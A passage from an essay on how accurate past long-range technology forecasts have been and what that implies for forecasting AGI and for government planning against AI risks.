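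The forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field did better than 50%. The panel gave some of its highest ratings to forecasts of widespread business use of computers and of satellite broadcasts received at home. Forecasts of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive, though he admits the wording is ambiguous. If they had given each one a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, far worse than if they had answered 50% every time. But nobody asked other experts about the same list in 1967, so it is hard to say whether getting 45% right was a poor result for such ambitious predictions.

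### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher success rate. Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including Ralph Peters's adventure novel *The War in 2020*. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted if a finished system in any country had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Judges could give partial credit.

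The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication, cyberwarfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. This difference matches Albright's result for computers. However, the graders were Army scientists judging progress in their own field, and they had to guess what some of the vaguer statements meant.

Kott and Perconti also made the forecasts easier to confirm and harder to interpret. Where a writer had said that a technology might be possible if research went well, they removed the condition and recorded a plain prediction. They excluded statements too vague to judge, and they didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted, although missing one may hurt an army more than preparing for one that never comes.

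### Whether and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test. It counted a forecast as successful only if the timing error was within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. Kott and Perconti report that about 38–39% of forecasts passed this test at both 1–5 years and 6–10 years, but only 14% did at 11 years or more.

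The same prediction can succeed under one scoring rule and fail under the other. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a new type of drone for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success, because the drone existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because they allow an error of 30% of the 24 years, or about seven years, so the drone would have had to appear between 2013 and 2027. "AGI by 2036" is therefore a much safer prediction than "AGI in 2036", and the success rate for one kind of prediction is weak evidence about the other.

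The equal success rates before and after five years are weaker evidence for the accuracy of forecasts of the next decade than they appear, because the rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A three-year forecast had to be right to within 11 months, while an eight-year forecast could miss by almost two and a half years. If the success rate stays the same while the permitted error grows, the typical miss in years also grows.

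Of the nine features that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods did best at predicting when. This is a reason to ask specialists whether an event is possible and to use trends and models to estimate its date. However, the methods may not have caused the difference, because people tend to use quantitative methods on things that already have a measured trend. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

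Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists in a field did no better than anyone else. Being right about what AI systems can do is therefore not enough reason to trust a forecaster's predictions about jobs or politics.

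### Muehlhauser's doubts about the record

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much from any of these long-range forecasting exercises. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so a grader can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident. Graders seldom had a simple method to compare the forecasts with, and many forecasters had little reason to try hard because nobody had planned to check their answers.

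Muehlhauser tried to improve the evidence on long-term forecasts by commissioning Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, to check at least 400 of them. The result disappointed him because the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985, a year just outside the permitted range. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

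The funder has since checked its staff's predictions about grants, and Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that longer-range predictions were no less accurate. However, staff typically scored their own predictions, and the scored predictions weren't a random sample. People may also make long-range predictions only when the answer seems fairly clear.

Muehlhauser's criticism is convincing for the overall success rates. The rate for long-range technology forecasts comes out at 14%, 45% or 76%, depending more on who set the rules for judging them than on how predictable technology is. His objections apply less to comparisons within a single study, where the same judges used the same rules for every field. Three studies found that forecasts about computing or information technology did better than others. His objections also apply less to the 25-year study, which came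 out after his review and has probabilities, a comparison group and a base rate. Its weakness is that so few countries acquired nuclear weapons.

### Is AI one of the predictable fields?

Albright thought computing was predictable because capability was already rising and cost was already falling in 1967, and both trends continued. AI has similar trends. Sarma and colleagues add that *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's performance improves as developers add computing power and data, have held with some regularity. Forecasters can also use today's orders and construction to estimate some of the computing power that will be available in 2029.

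But Kahn and Wiener's successful predictions were mostly about computers becoming cheaper, better connected and more widely used. Marvin Minsky could see the same hardware trends when he made his failed prediction about AI in 1967. The good record of computing forecasts therefore supports forecasts about AI's inputs and costs much more than it supports forecasts about AGI.

Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because specialists knew what a country needed to build them. They could look for a weapons programme, a hostile neighbour and the lack of a protective ally. Forecasters of AGI don't have an agreed list of requirements. Forecasters of automated coding are in a better position because they can watch agents take on a programmer's work part by part. They still have to guess how much of the job remains.

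Secrecy makes AI harder to forecast, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed, but it may not be the worst obstacle. Outsiders could predict the success of North Korea's secret weapons programme because even a secret programme leaves some visible signs. A large data centre is at least as hard to hide as a reactor, though a new training method leaves no visible sign.

Feedback is a more serious problem. If AI speeds up AI research, a small mistake about this year's speed-up becomes a large one within a few years, and getting next year's forecast right doesn't rule it out. The error formula for trends assumes steady average progress with random shocks, so it doesn't allow for this. The spread of nuclear weapons didn't involve this kind of feedback, because uranium doesn't improve the process of enriching it.

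Finally, the nuclear forecasters could study the countries that already had the bomb and compare about 20 candidates, while AGI forecasters have no past arrival of AGI to study. A record of predicting benchmark scores, revenue and computing power is good evidence of someone's judgement about those things over the next few years. It is weaker evidence for their AGI date, which also depends on how much human work those measures leave out and how strong the feedback will be, and shorter forecasts hardly test either.

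### Acting on forecasts nobody can verify

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from comparable past cases or from a well-tested theory, and they say neither exists for human extinction caused by AI. That leaves personal judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can judge very rare events accurately. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* similarly argues that the long-range answers from one forecasting tournament read more like opinion polls than forecasts.

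We can't check small probabilities of extinction against experience. AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction, and superforecasters gave a lower one. If the world went through 100 separate developments that each carried a 3% risk, it would still have a 5% chance of surviving them all. Surviving one would therefore tell us almost nothing about which group was right.

Sarma and colleagues agree that the estimates are immature, but they don't think governments have to wait for better ones. They argue that officials should pick AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and develop responses to them, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) goes further and calls accuracy "not necessarily required for a successful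 forecast", because nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate. That seems too lenient. Kott and Perconti warn that a misleading forecast is worse than none, and a government that spends money preparing for the wrong future has less to spend on preparing for the one that occurs.

The disagreement matters less for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and some precaution would reduce that loss by a tenth, or $100 billion (all figures here are invented). The precaution is worth buying at $1 billion if the chance of disaster is above 1%, but at $30 billion only if the chance is above 30%. If credible estimates run from 5% to 50%, officials can buy the cheap precaution without settling which estimate is right, but the case for the expensive one depends on the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. RAND's approach doesn't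 avoid this problem, because somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for and how much to spend on each.

Sarma and colleagues propose triggers, observable events that would make planners reassess their assumptions. Examples include an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. They would tie other decisions to different evidence. For instance, help for workers could follow measured job losses.

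Triggers are useful to anyone who doubts ten-year forecasts, because planners can replace one distant prediction with a series of shorter ones and check them along the way. But a trigger needs resolution criteria as much as a forecast does. For example, the software package that Claude Opus 4.7 built alone for Epoch AI arguably already meets the RAND researchers' first condition, but they didn't specify a success rate and may not have had a single success in mind.

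A trigger also has to come early enough for governments to respond. If automated AI research would lead to much more powerful systems within a year, and a government needs three years to pass a law and hire people to enforce it, a government that waits for the trigger will be at least two years late. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. Governments can delay quick measures until the evidence is clearer, but to have slow ones ready in time, they have to start them based on a long-range forecast.
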